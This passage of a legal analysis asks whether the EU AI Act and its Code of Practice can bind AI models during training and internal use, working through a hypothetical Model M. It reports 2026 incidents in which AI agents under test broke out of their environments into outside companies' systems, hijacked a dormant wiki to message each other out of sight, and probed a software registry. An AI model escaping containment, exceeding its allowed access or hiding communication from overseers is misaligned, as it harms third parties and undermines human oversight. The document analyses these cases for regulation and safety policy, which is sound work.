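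Other EU laws suggest a broader idea of science. The recitals to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, include technological development, applied research and privately funded research, which would cover much of what an AI company does. Wyber (2026) reports in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR, and expects that a definition agreed there could become a reference point for other EU laws. REACH already defines research for chemicals, although Wyber says that no EU instrument currently defines it in its operative provisions. A broad definition in the GDPR would make the chemicals analogy less attractive to a court.

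Article 2(6) would not exempt Model M. The developer trained M to sell it, so M was not "specifically developed" for science, however "science" is defined. The case is harder if a team builds a system on top of M only to study proteins. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo thinks the "or" might exempt the system without exempting the model inside it.

### Model M from 1 April

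Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), the summary that accompanied the memorandum, says a case can be made that the Act "kicks in once an AI system is released, either internally or externally". On this reading, the Act would cover 183 of the 273 days before Model M's public release, but not the other 90. Variations on the case show that this result depends a lot on where people use M and what they use it for.

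| What the developer does before October | The system | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in the Union use a coding assistant built on M | Covered from 1 April, as own use | Covered from 1 April through Recital 97, at least if the use is essential to a product or affects rights |
| Staff in California use the assistant, and colleagues in Dublin work with its output | Probably covered, through the output | Doubtful: the recital requires a system on the market or in service, and own use counts only "in the Union" |
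| Staff in California use the assistant, and nothing reaches the Union | Outside | Outside until release |
| Researchers plant a fault in a small model built only for that study | Outside, as scientific research | Outside, as scientific research |
| The developer only tests M | Outside, under the pre-market exemption | Outside, under the pre-market exemption |

The Dublin case shows a gap in the memorandum's argument. The Act's rules on deployers and output can cover a company because of its system, but Pistillo's argument extends that coverage to the model only if somebody has put the system into service or on the market. A foreign developer that allows access only in its own country and sends only results abroad might therefore have duties for its assistant but none for M.

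The training run from January to March remains outside the law on every version of this view. Pistillo reads the exemption in Article 2(8) as covering the time before any deployment, internal or external, and finds this fully consistent with his view of internal use. He is unsure how much of the work before deployment it protects, which could be all of it, from early experiments through pre-training to the later rounds that shape a model's behaviour, or only some. But none of his four routes makes a training run count as the use of a system. An authority that wanted to halt M in February would therefore have no law that applied to it. By June the law would apply, but the authority would still have to find a power in it to halt M.

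The Act may still cover an older model that the developer uses to manage M's training, because that older model is in internal use. The training run itself would stay exempt.

The other way depends on when internal use begins. Developers often try out unfinished versions, and the European Commission treats successive stages of a model's development as the same model. If the engineers start using an early version of M for real work on 1 March, then on Pistillo's reading M is on the market from that day. Article 2(8) exempts only development before that point, so the last 31 days of training, about a third of the run, would no longer be exempt.

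## The Commission's view after AI models broke out of tests in 2026

Lawyers argued about unreleased models mostly in the abstract until July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and on 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. OpenAI (2026) said the agent ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later the company said the pre-release model was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release and had since deactivated. The models had also got into four accounts on four other online services.

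According to 黃 (2026), in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*, Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that its models had also entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. Two older OpenAI incidents also came to light that month. In May, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to message each other, and they had interacted with the software registry RubyGems.

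Whether these models were already on the EU market matters a great deal legally, but it is not always clear. Bot Mutiny, relaying Euronews, dates both the OpenAI and the Anthropic incidents to before the models were placed on the market. That is right for OpenAI's prototype but doubtful for GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI called only the prototype "pre-release". Soares describes Google's model only as "a Gemini AI model", so its status is unclear.

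### The official's position

A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, took a position between the two readings of the Act. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The official gave the example of Hugging Face, an American company that operates worldwide. The incident affected customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

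On this view, the developer of Model M can test it throughout the spring without interference from the AI Office. If M breaks out of a test on 10 February and into a Dutch company's servers, the Act becomes enforceable that day, almost eight months before M's release.

The official's wording resembles the Act's definition of systemic risk. Article 3(65) describes a risk with "a significant impact on the Union market", because of a model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to, among other things, public security. An agent that breaks into other companies' servers is a good example of such a risk. But the definition does not set the date from which the Act applies. If it did, the Commission would not have to wait for an escape, because the definition also includes foreseeable harm.

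The Commission has a better argument based on the purpose of the pre-market exemption. Lawmakers could exempt testing because a test normally affects nobody outside the company, but that reason no longer applies once an agent is active on someone else's servers. A court might therefore hold that such activity is no longer "testing" under Article 2(8). The same article already denies the exemption to testing in real-world conditions, which suggests that lawmakers cared about outsiders, although that exception covers only planned trials.

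The Commission could also cite Article 2(1)(c), which covers foreign providers when the output of their system "is used in the Union". The commands an agent sends to a server might count as output, but the victim of a break-in does not use them in any ordinary sense. The provision also concerns systems, not models.

The main difficulty is that Article 2(8) does not mention effects and ends the exemption when an AI is placed on the market or put into service. An escape is neither of those, which is why Scannell called the idea "a bit of a stretch".

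It is also unclear how large an effect would have to be. If a few affected customers are enough, most escapes onto the internet would qualify, because nearly every big online service has some European customers. If the Act requires a significant impact on the market, a break-in at one small firm would not qualify.

The comparison with a virus doesn't help the Commission much either, because laboratories that handle dangerous viruses have to follow safety rules before anything gets out.

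The official's position is a weak reading of Article 2(8), even if it is a reasonable compromise. The Commission may not need it in the Hugging Face case, because the exemption covers only testing before a model is placed on the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market in July, the exemption did not protect OpenAI's tests of that model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU. The argument from market placement would not work for an incident that involved only a prototype.

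The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes the Digital SME Alliance, a lobby for small technology firms, calling the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence". A developer could object to the use of new powers against older conduct. The Commission could answer that the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and that only the enforcement powers are new.

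### From the first requests to a possible investigation

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that makers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their special duties. By the end of the month, it was publicly known that more than 30 providers had received a request. Most had not yet been in informal contact with the Office, according to an Agence Europe report cited by Cornelißen. In mid-September, the Commission had still not said whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

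Some of the questions concerned the security of models. Constantin reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said on 9 October that these questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. So the Office was already asking about companies' test environments, although the anonymous official ruled out enforcement during testing.

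A company can't safely ignore such questions. Cornelißen notes that the Commission may fine a provider for a false, incomplete or misleading answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in Europe, so the Office can question them as providers whatever the status of their prototypes. It is less certain whether they must answer questions that concern only a prototype.

The Commission then took a harder tone in public. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen, this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised recall in connection with specific incidents. A model can be recalled only if its provider has supplied it to somebody, so the threat applies far more clearly to GPT-5.6 Sol than to the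 prototype.

The following week another spokesperson was asked about a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow down AI development, and said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Soares reports that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, nevertheless promised to bring the leading laboratories together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. Unlike a halt order, such a meeting depends on the companies' consent.

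On 14 October Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. The same day in Dublin, Virkkunen announced that the Office had "started enforcing these rules", but she did not name either company. The week before, she had met the Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise the Commission. Bot Mutiny writes that the experts were worried that many incidents might go unreported and that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives.

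Regnier told reporters that by 25 November each company had received two requests and answered both, and that the latest replies had arrived the day before. 黃 reports that in the second round the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, how many had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Regnier refused to publish the numbers. The Commission would need to ask about effects in the EU if it meant to rely on the official's reading.

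Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. This is a different theory, and it fits the question about risk assessments. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the replies. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. As of 6 December the Commission had not found either company in breach.

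This second theory goes further than the official's position. A developer that assesses a risk badly does so before the model escapes, so the escape is only evidence of the earlier failure. If that failure broke the law, the duty to assess risks must already have applied to at least one of the models during the tests. In principle, the Commission could then have acted before anyone outside the company was harmed. This would be hard to reconcile with a promise not to enforce in the testing phase, unless the Commission limited its case to models already on the market.

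### Which incidents a developer must report

An authority that can act only after a model escapes needs to know that it has escaped. Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI's three known cases did not follow this process.

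| OpenAI incident | How the public learned of it | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July | Yes |
| German-language wiki, May | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Yes, according to most accounts |
| RubyGems, May | Independent researchers published it on 11 September | No |

The sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported the hijacking of the German wiki to the Commission. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that Regnier, asked about the case on 7 September, said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says the report was about the wiki. On 18 September, however, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé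 un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported that case. The earlier accounts seem more reliable because they rest on a named spokesman's statement about the wiki itself. The Commission refused to say when the report had arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

There is no such disagreement about the RubyGems incident. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. The researchers who revealed the case said OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the more serious allegation.

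Whether OpenAI broke the law by not reporting RubyGems is harder to say. Soares treats the report as a legal requirement, but Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how grave an incident must be. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
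- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

According to DLA Piper (2025), many of these terms are vague or undefined, which industry has criticised. The definition also refers to "an AI system", whereas the reporting duty in Article 55 falls on providers of models. If OpenAI's account of the RubyGems incident is right, the incident probably caused none of the four outcomes.

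The wiki case may not have met the definition either. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and agents chatting on an abandoned website fell far short of serious harm to property. Hennis suggests that OpenAI filed anyway because a narrow reading would have looked bad just after it had promised to disclose more. Reporting also carries less risk for a company than it might fear, since under the Code of Practice a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

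Hennis also points out that the Code covers a wider category of events than the Act. Companies that signed the Code must reassess their safety framework if serious incidents or "near misses" suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. An escape that harmed nobody could be a near miss. But the company does the reassessment itself, and the AI Office may not hear about the event that prompted it.

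The Hugging Face break-in was much more serious, and OpenAI reported it. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published in Lawfare, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Act required this report but may not require one for future incidents. The Act's wording gives good grounds for that worry. If the Hugging Face tests had involved only the prototype, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report because a model used purely for research is not yet a general-purpose model. Even if the Commission won the argument about unreleased models, an escape that causes a lot of alarm but little measurable harm could still fall outside the Act's definition of a serious incident.

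### Why the official's reading cannot support a preventive halt

Suppose that on 1 February a test shows that an early version of Model M can break out of its environment, and the developer decides to keep training it. The AI Office might learn of this from an employee through its whistleblower tool. On the official's reading, it could do nothing, because M has not escaped and has had no effect on the EU market. The test result would be excellent evidence for ordering a halt before any harm occurs, but it comes from the phase in which the Commission says it won't enforce.

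If M then escapes on 10 February, the Act becomes enforceable with 49 days of training left. The Office would still need a power to stop the run, and it would have to move much faster than it did in 2026. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, and the public learned of its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic 73 days later. At that speed, the public would learn of the first questions about M on 24 April, more than three weeks after the end of training. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Office was new to the job and both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. But the wiki and RubyGems incidents took about four months to become public, which is longer than M's whole training run.

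The developer may also have dealt with the escaped model by then. OpenAI shut down its prototype within about a week of acknowledging the break-in, before the AI Office had any enforcement powers. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can say they have fixed the problem, or that they have shut down one model and are using another. He thinks the more important question is which powers could prevent the next incident. The official's reading does not identify any, because the next model has not escaped and would again be exempt during its own tests.

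Pandit suggested that regulators spell out what they could demand of companies, possibly including limits on a model's internet access until the company has solved its safety problems. Such limits would be much milder than a halt order and would let training continue. They would still restrict how a company tests its models, so regulators could impose them on an unreleased model only under a law that applies before the model escapes.

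Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead the negotiations on the Act, is more confident about the existing powers. He told Soares that the AI Office can obtain access to models, run independent evaluations, require companies to reduce risks and "ultimately restrict or recall dangerous models placed on the EU market". He thinks the Office lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. But he describes the strongest of these powers only in relation to models on the market. More staff would help the Office investigate escapes faster but would not make the Act apply any earlier.

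Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, called the information requests "a necessary first step" but said they were not enough to enforce the Act.

The prospect of a fine might still prevent some escapes, because a developer that risks losing 3% of its turnover has a reason to build better test environments and perhaps to postpone a dangerous test. How well this works depends on what defence a company can offer after an incident. Gianmarco Gori compared this with EU product liability law, which lets manufacturers argue in their defence that they never meant to let the product out of their hands. He said the question for AI is whether a company need only say that it did not want the incident, or whether regulators should look at what it did to prevent it. The second approach would give developers a much stronger incentive to be careful.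 Even so, the developer would decide whether to stop a training run, and an authority could only punish a bad decision afterwards.

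## Whether EU duties for general-purpose models apply before release

The Commission official's promise not to enforce "in the testing phase" is hard to reconcile with the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. Article 51 defines models with systemic risk, Article 52 requires their providers to notify the Commission, and Article 55 requires them to control the risks. Parts of the chapter plainly concern what a developer does before release. If the duties apply during training, EU law covers Model M in February. Otherwise, the developer is largely unconstrained until release in October, as long as its records are in order by then.

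Under Article 51, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model as carrying systemic risk if it considers the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to this standard. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission says that the standard is not a fixed level of capability, because the best models keep improving.

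Model M's chips perform 4×10^19 operations a second, so they reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days. If the run starts at midnight on 1 January, M crosses the threshold on the evening of 3 January, with 97% of its training still to come.

M is probably still a poor model on 3 January, but the presumption depends on computation, not performance. The developer can try to rebut it, but under the guidelines it should then submit information on the capabilities it anticipates, including forecasts of test scores. A company that paid for M because it expected to beat its rivals would struggle to argue that M will be mediocre. The Commission also does not accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the class, and the duties continue to apply while it considers the developer's arguments.

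Article 55 then imposes four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55* lists a model's "development", along with its release and use, as a possible source of systemic risks, which counts against reading these duties as limited to released models. Recital 114 calls for appropriate measures "along the entire model's lifecycle", and Recital 115 calls for much the same in cybersecurity. Early protection makes practical sense because a thief would get the same model by copying M in March as in November.

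The Act does not say when a model's lifecycle begins, but the Commission's guidelines place it at "the start of the large pre-training run", which they define as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities. Smaller experiments before that run are not part of the lifecycle. Everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle. M's lifecycle therefore starts on 1 January. The guidelines say the provider must assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously from then on, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions.

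### When the notice falls due

The European Commission's *Article 52* reproduces the notification provision as it stood in July 2026. A provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and at the latest two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities "or it becomes known that it will be met". The future tense suggests that lawmakers wanted some providers to notify the Commission before their models met the condition.

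According to Recital 112, providers can tell before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold, because training takes a lot of planning, including the allocation of computing resources. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total computation before the large run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the two-week notification period begins. If it is below, the provider has to keep tracking the computation it uses, because later rounds of training also count.

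For Model M, the deadline depends on what "becomes known" means and on when the duty starts to bind at all.

| Event that starts the two weeks | Date | Latest notice | Training left after that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer settles M's computing budget a month ahead | 1 December | 15 December | All 90 days |
| The developer makes its estimate on the eve of the run | 31 December | 14 January | 76 days |
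| M actually passes 10^25 operations | 3 January | 17 January | 73 days |
| M enters internal use, if that counts as market placement | 1 April | 15 April | None |
| M is released | 1 October | 15 October | None |

A developer could object to the first two dates because nobody *knows* in December what will happen in January, since chips fail and companies abandon runs. Under the guidelines, the provider need only be able to reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the condition, which is a looser test than the Act's "known". But the objection gains M's developer very little, because M crosses the threshold so quickly that waiting for the actual crossing postpones the deadline by three days compared with an estimate on the eve of the run.

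It would matter more to a smaller company. With 5,000 of the same chips instead of 100,000, a 90-day run would total about 1.6×10^25 operations and would not cross the threshold until 27 February. Notice would then be due by 13 March instead of 14 January, with 18 days of training left.

The notice gives the Commission little information. According to the guidelines, it should contain in particular the estimated amount of computation, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider arrived at it. In mid-January the AI Office would thus learn that a company was training a model with 3.1×10^26 operations, but not necessarily what M could do or what had happened in tests. Still, the Office would not learn of the run so early under any other rule in the chapter.

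If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider. The guidelines treat the systemic-risk duties as having applied since the model met the condition, so a provider cannot delay them by failing to notify.

### Whether the duties can bind a model in training

All of this assumes that M is a general-purpose AI model in January. Articles 51, 52 and 55 refer only to such models, and the exclusion in Article 3(63) may keep M out of the definition until release. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says the Act "only regulates AI models that are placed on the EU market" and cites both Article 3(63) and the pre-market exemption in Article 2(8). On this view, M's developer owes no notice until October.

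The problem with IAPP's reading is that the phrase "becomes known that it will be met" would then cover few cases. It would still apply to a model already on the market whose provider was planning more large-scale training. For instance, a company might release a model after 8×10^24 operations and then decide to use another 4×10^24 to improve it. But Recital 112 describes planning a model's training and reserving the computing power for it, which for most models happens well before they are on the market.

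The Commission has long held that some duties apply during development. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that a Commission question-and-answer paper recognised this, "implicitly or explicitly", for the duties to give notice, document training and testing, and mitigate the sources of systemic risk. The Commission's FAQ on the guidelines says that providers must notify it "when developing a model with systemic risk". The Commission also told Soares that the duty to control systemic risk starts with the large pre-training run.

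Two respectable legal arguments support that position. Courts often prefer a specific rule to a general one, and Article 52 is specific about notice. One could also argue that Article 3(63) excludes only models *used for* research or development, and that M in January is not being used for anything because it is still under development. But this reading doesn't remove the pre-market exemption in Article 2(8), which applies whether or not M is a general-purpose model.

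Article 2(8) is easier to reconcile with some duties than with others. A court could enforce a duty to send the Commission a letter without restricting research or development. But if a duty to reduce risks that arise from development required the developer to change how it trained M, or to stop training it, the duty would regulate the activity that Article 2(8) exempts.

A third answer, which avoids much of this conflict, is that the developer may have no enforceable duties in February but becomes answerable for the whole lifecycle, including the training run, when it releases M in October. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* comes close to this when it says that "once a model qualifies" as a general-purpose model, the obligations apply from the start of its pre-training run. Pharmaceutical law is roughly comparable. A company that wants to sell a drug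 needs records of trials it ran years earlier, and it cannot create them afterwards.

This suits the duty to keep technical documentation very well. The guidelines require a provider to draw up the documents for each model "placed on the market" and keep them up to date throughout the lifecycle. A company can do that only if it recorded its training methods during training. The guidelines' passage on systemic risk refers to "each model" without the words "placed on the market", which suggests that the Commission wants more than good records for systemic risk.

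The notice requirement is hard to reconcile with the look-back answer. Suppose M's developer sends nothing in January and notifies the Commission on 1 October, the day of release. If it had no duty in January, fining it for missing a January deadline seems unfair. The Commission could reply that the duty was conditional, so that a developer who intends to sell a model in the Union must notify during training but owes nothing if it changes its mind. The same FAQ gives this reading some support, because it requires notice of models with systemic risk "to be placed on the EU market". That wording covers M, which its developer always meant to sell, but would leave out a prototype like OpenAI's, which the company said it never meant to release.

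The look-back answer leaves a serious gap for models that never reach the market. Suppose a developer trains Model P on the same chips and data as M but plans to keep it for its own research. P is as capable as M and poses the same risk of breaking out of a test, yet its developer may never have to account for the training. A developer that found M alarming in September could also cancel the release and escape responsibility for what it did in the spring, although regulators would presumably want it to cancel.

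Internal use might close part of this gap. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) reads Recital 97 broadly, allowing its exception for purely internal processes only to models without systemic risk. A model as large as M could then never rely on the exception. M and P would both count as placed on the market once M's developer put an internal system containing M into service in the Union. The Commission's more recent FAQ doesn't mention this limit, so it is unclear how firmly the Commission still holds this view. Even the broad reading would apply only from 1 April, after M's training had ended.

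Pistillo rightly separates the question of whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company from the question of what a provider must do before publicly releasing a model that the Act does cover. Pistillo cites Article 55 and the Code of Practice as examples of these pre-release duties. So someone can believe that M's provider must assess risks in February and still doubt that anyone must do so for P.

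The look-back answer seems to fit the Act as a whole best, although the notice is probably an exception that binds during training. This answer is consistent with Article 2(8) and explains why the Act refers to development and to the whole lifecycle. The Commission's stronger reading is possible, but it depends heavily on recitals and on the Commission's own guidelines, which do not bind a court. A company that plans to sell in Europe would behave much the same under either reading, because it would have to do the work during training anyway. The difference matters greatly to the AI Office, because only the stronger reading would let it find in February that M's developer was in breach of Article 55.

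### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 gives little detail on how often to test a model or when a risk is too high. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) adds this detail and addresses development and internal use much more explicitly than the Act does. The chapter applies to the models that signatories "are developing, making available on the market, and/or using". Its glossary defines use as use "by the Signatory or other actors", so the commitments also cover work with a model by a signatory's own engineers.

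Each signatory first writes a framework explaining how it will assess and control systemic risks. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. If M's developer gives notice on 14 January, the framework has to be ready by 11 February, and the AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days. The Office would therefore see the framework while M was still in training.

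Under Measure 1.2, the signatory assesses risks continuously throughout the model's lifecycle. During development, it does this mostly through "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points it chooses. It can define these by time, computation or stage of development, among other things. M's developer might test after every 5×10^25 operations, which would mean six checks during the run, about one every two weeks.

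The full process is much more demanding. The company has to identify and analyse each systemic risk, decide whether it is acceptable and, if it isn't, add safeguards and start again. But the Code requires this only before the model reaches the market, unless the lighter tests give reason to do it sooner. A signatory that does not regard internal use as market placement could let all its staff use M from 1 April based on automated tests and finish the full assessment in September. A company worried about what M might do on its own network would need the full assessment before staff started using it.

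Measure 4.2 is the promise closest to a halt. Signatories will proceed with the development, release or use of a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon won't be, they must take appropriate measures "prior to proceeding", which means they have to stop until they have dealt with the problem.

The Code then names milder measures. The company may have to keep the model off the market, or restrict, withdraw or recall it. It must also add safeguards and repeat the risk assessment. The list does not include interrupting a training run or closing internal access, although the general promise covers both.

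Suppose the 1 February test shows that M can break out, and the developer's framework requires a model with this ability to run only on machines cut off from the internet. Under Measure 4.2, the company should stop, move M to such machines, and repeat its assessment. If it then finds the risk acceptable, it can resume training, perhaps only days later. This procedure is sensible, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve the decision to resume.

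The Code's rules on incidents are also stricter than the Act's definition would suggest. The Act's list of serious incidents has no separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, but a signatory to the Code must report such a breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. This includes cases where a model copies itself out of secure storage. If M broke into a Dutch company's servers on 10 February and its developer noticed the same day, the first report would be due by 15 February.

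### What the AI Office learns, and when

Most of what the AI Office would want to know is in the Model Report, a signatory's account of one model and its risks. In Measure 7.1, Samwald and colleagues ask for the model's past and expected uses, including any role in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. A developer that used Model M to write training code for Model N over the summer would have to disclose it. The report must also describe the versions in use and how their safeguards differ, which should reveal any internal version with fewer restrictions than the public one.

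Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify its view that the risks are acceptable, say what would make that justification fail, and describe how it decided to proceed with development and use. Measure 7.3 requires it to include the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company must also include any particular test run that matters to understanding a risk, so M's break-out on 1 February should appear in the report.

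However, the report isn't due until M reaches the market. If that happens on 1 October, the AI Office reads about the February test eight months after it took place and six months after training ended. A signatory acting in good faith can take another 15 business days if it sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding.

The AI Office may learn about M earlier from reports on other models. Signatories normally update the report on their most capable released models at least every six months. Under Measure 7.3, they should describe how they will develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems, and how "more advanced models" may differ from current ones. If M's developer already sells an older model, an update in February should include some information about what is coming. The Code requires only a high-level description, though, and companies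 will be wary of revealing their plans.

Signatories also have to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment so that they can show them to the Office on request. If the Office knew about M from the January notice, it could ask why the developer had resumed training after the February test, and the company would have to have an answer on file. But the Office would have to think of asking, when it may know nothing for certain about M except its size.

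### Who judges the risk

Under Measure 4.1, the company defines its own tiers of risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The company must also explain how it will use the tiers and leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that underestimate the model. These requirements force it to commit to a standard in advance, which is much better than deciding after a bad test result how bad is too bad, but a company that wants to keep training can set the tiers high.

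Outsiders have a limited role in a company's decision to proceed with development, release or use. The framework must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" external actors, including governments, influence that decision. A company could truthfully write that external actors have no influence. Under the Code, independent evaluators should take part in some assessments. Their findings inform the decision, but the company still makes it.

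The AI Office does not have to accept the company's conclusion. Under the Code, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the Office could decide that M's developer had set its tiers too high and had failed to mitigate a risk under Article 55. For a model still in training, the Office would first have to win the argument about Articles 2(8) and 3(63), which the Code doesn't settle. The Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions wherever the two conflict, and it defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. A lawyer could therefore argue that even the promise in Measure 4.2 begins only when M meets the Act's definition. That argument would be embarrassing for a signatory, since the first recital of the chapter expressly includes development before market placement.

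Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one relevant here. Most leading Western developers have thus promised not to continue developing a model whose risks they consider unacceptable.

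Meta has not signed the Code of Practice. It announced before the first signatures that it would stay out, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories. These companies must still comply with Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that they place on the EU market, and must show by other adequate means that they do. However, they have not made the specific promise in Measure 4.2. The Act requires them to mitigate risks from development, but it does not explicitly require them to stop developing if they fail.

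A signatory that departs from the Code doesn't automatically break the law, but it can no longer rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance and has to defend its conduct under Article 55. During the Code's first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission has said it will enforce full compliance from 2 August 2026, and a large developer can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

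A large fine may well persuade a company to take its own limits seriously, but the company still makes the decision. Neither Article 55 nor the Code requires M's developer to ask permission to continue training or to wait for an answer from the AI Office. They require developers to stop when the developers themselves judge a risk to be too high. If M's developer wrongly concludes on 2 February that the risk is acceptable, these rules give the Office grounds to dispute the assessment, at least on the Commission's reading. Training continues in the meantime unless the Office can find a power elsewhere in the Act to stop it.

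## Whether any EU authority can order a halt

No provision of the AI Act expressly lets an authority stop a training run, and a court would probably not read such a power into the Act's general wording. An authority could more realistically order a company to stop using a model internally. In August 2026 the AI Office gained powers over systems that companies build on their own models, and these can cover systems that only the company's staff use. For Model M, the Office could do little more than investigate before 31 March. From 1 April it would have an arguable but untested case for making the staff stop using it.

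### Questions and evaluations

The AI Office began with its mildest power, the request for information. *Article 91*, published by the European Commission, lets the Commission ask a provider for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, or for anything else it needs to check compliance with the Act. If M's developer already sells an older model, it is a provider and has to answer. Its answers about how it assesses risk could reveal a lot about M, but even alarming answers would not oblige the developer to change anything.

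Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, after consulting the Board, where the member states sit. It may do this to check compliance when it lacks enough information, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It does not have to send questions before investigating systemic risks.

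The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can ask for access to everything the provider's own employees can reach, and can make the provider switch off logs that would show what the evaluators are doing. These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

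But the developer can keep training M while the evaluators work, so the Office may learn little about the late March version from a test of the 10 February version.

The day after the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission "can evaluate models before release". This is correct if the Commission's duties for general-purpose models start with the pre-training run. It is also correct for a new version of a model already on the market, because the Commission treats successive versions as one model. It is doubtful for a company's first model, or for a prototype the company never means to sell, because Article 92 covers only general-purpose AI models, and Article 3(63), which defines them, may exclude both.

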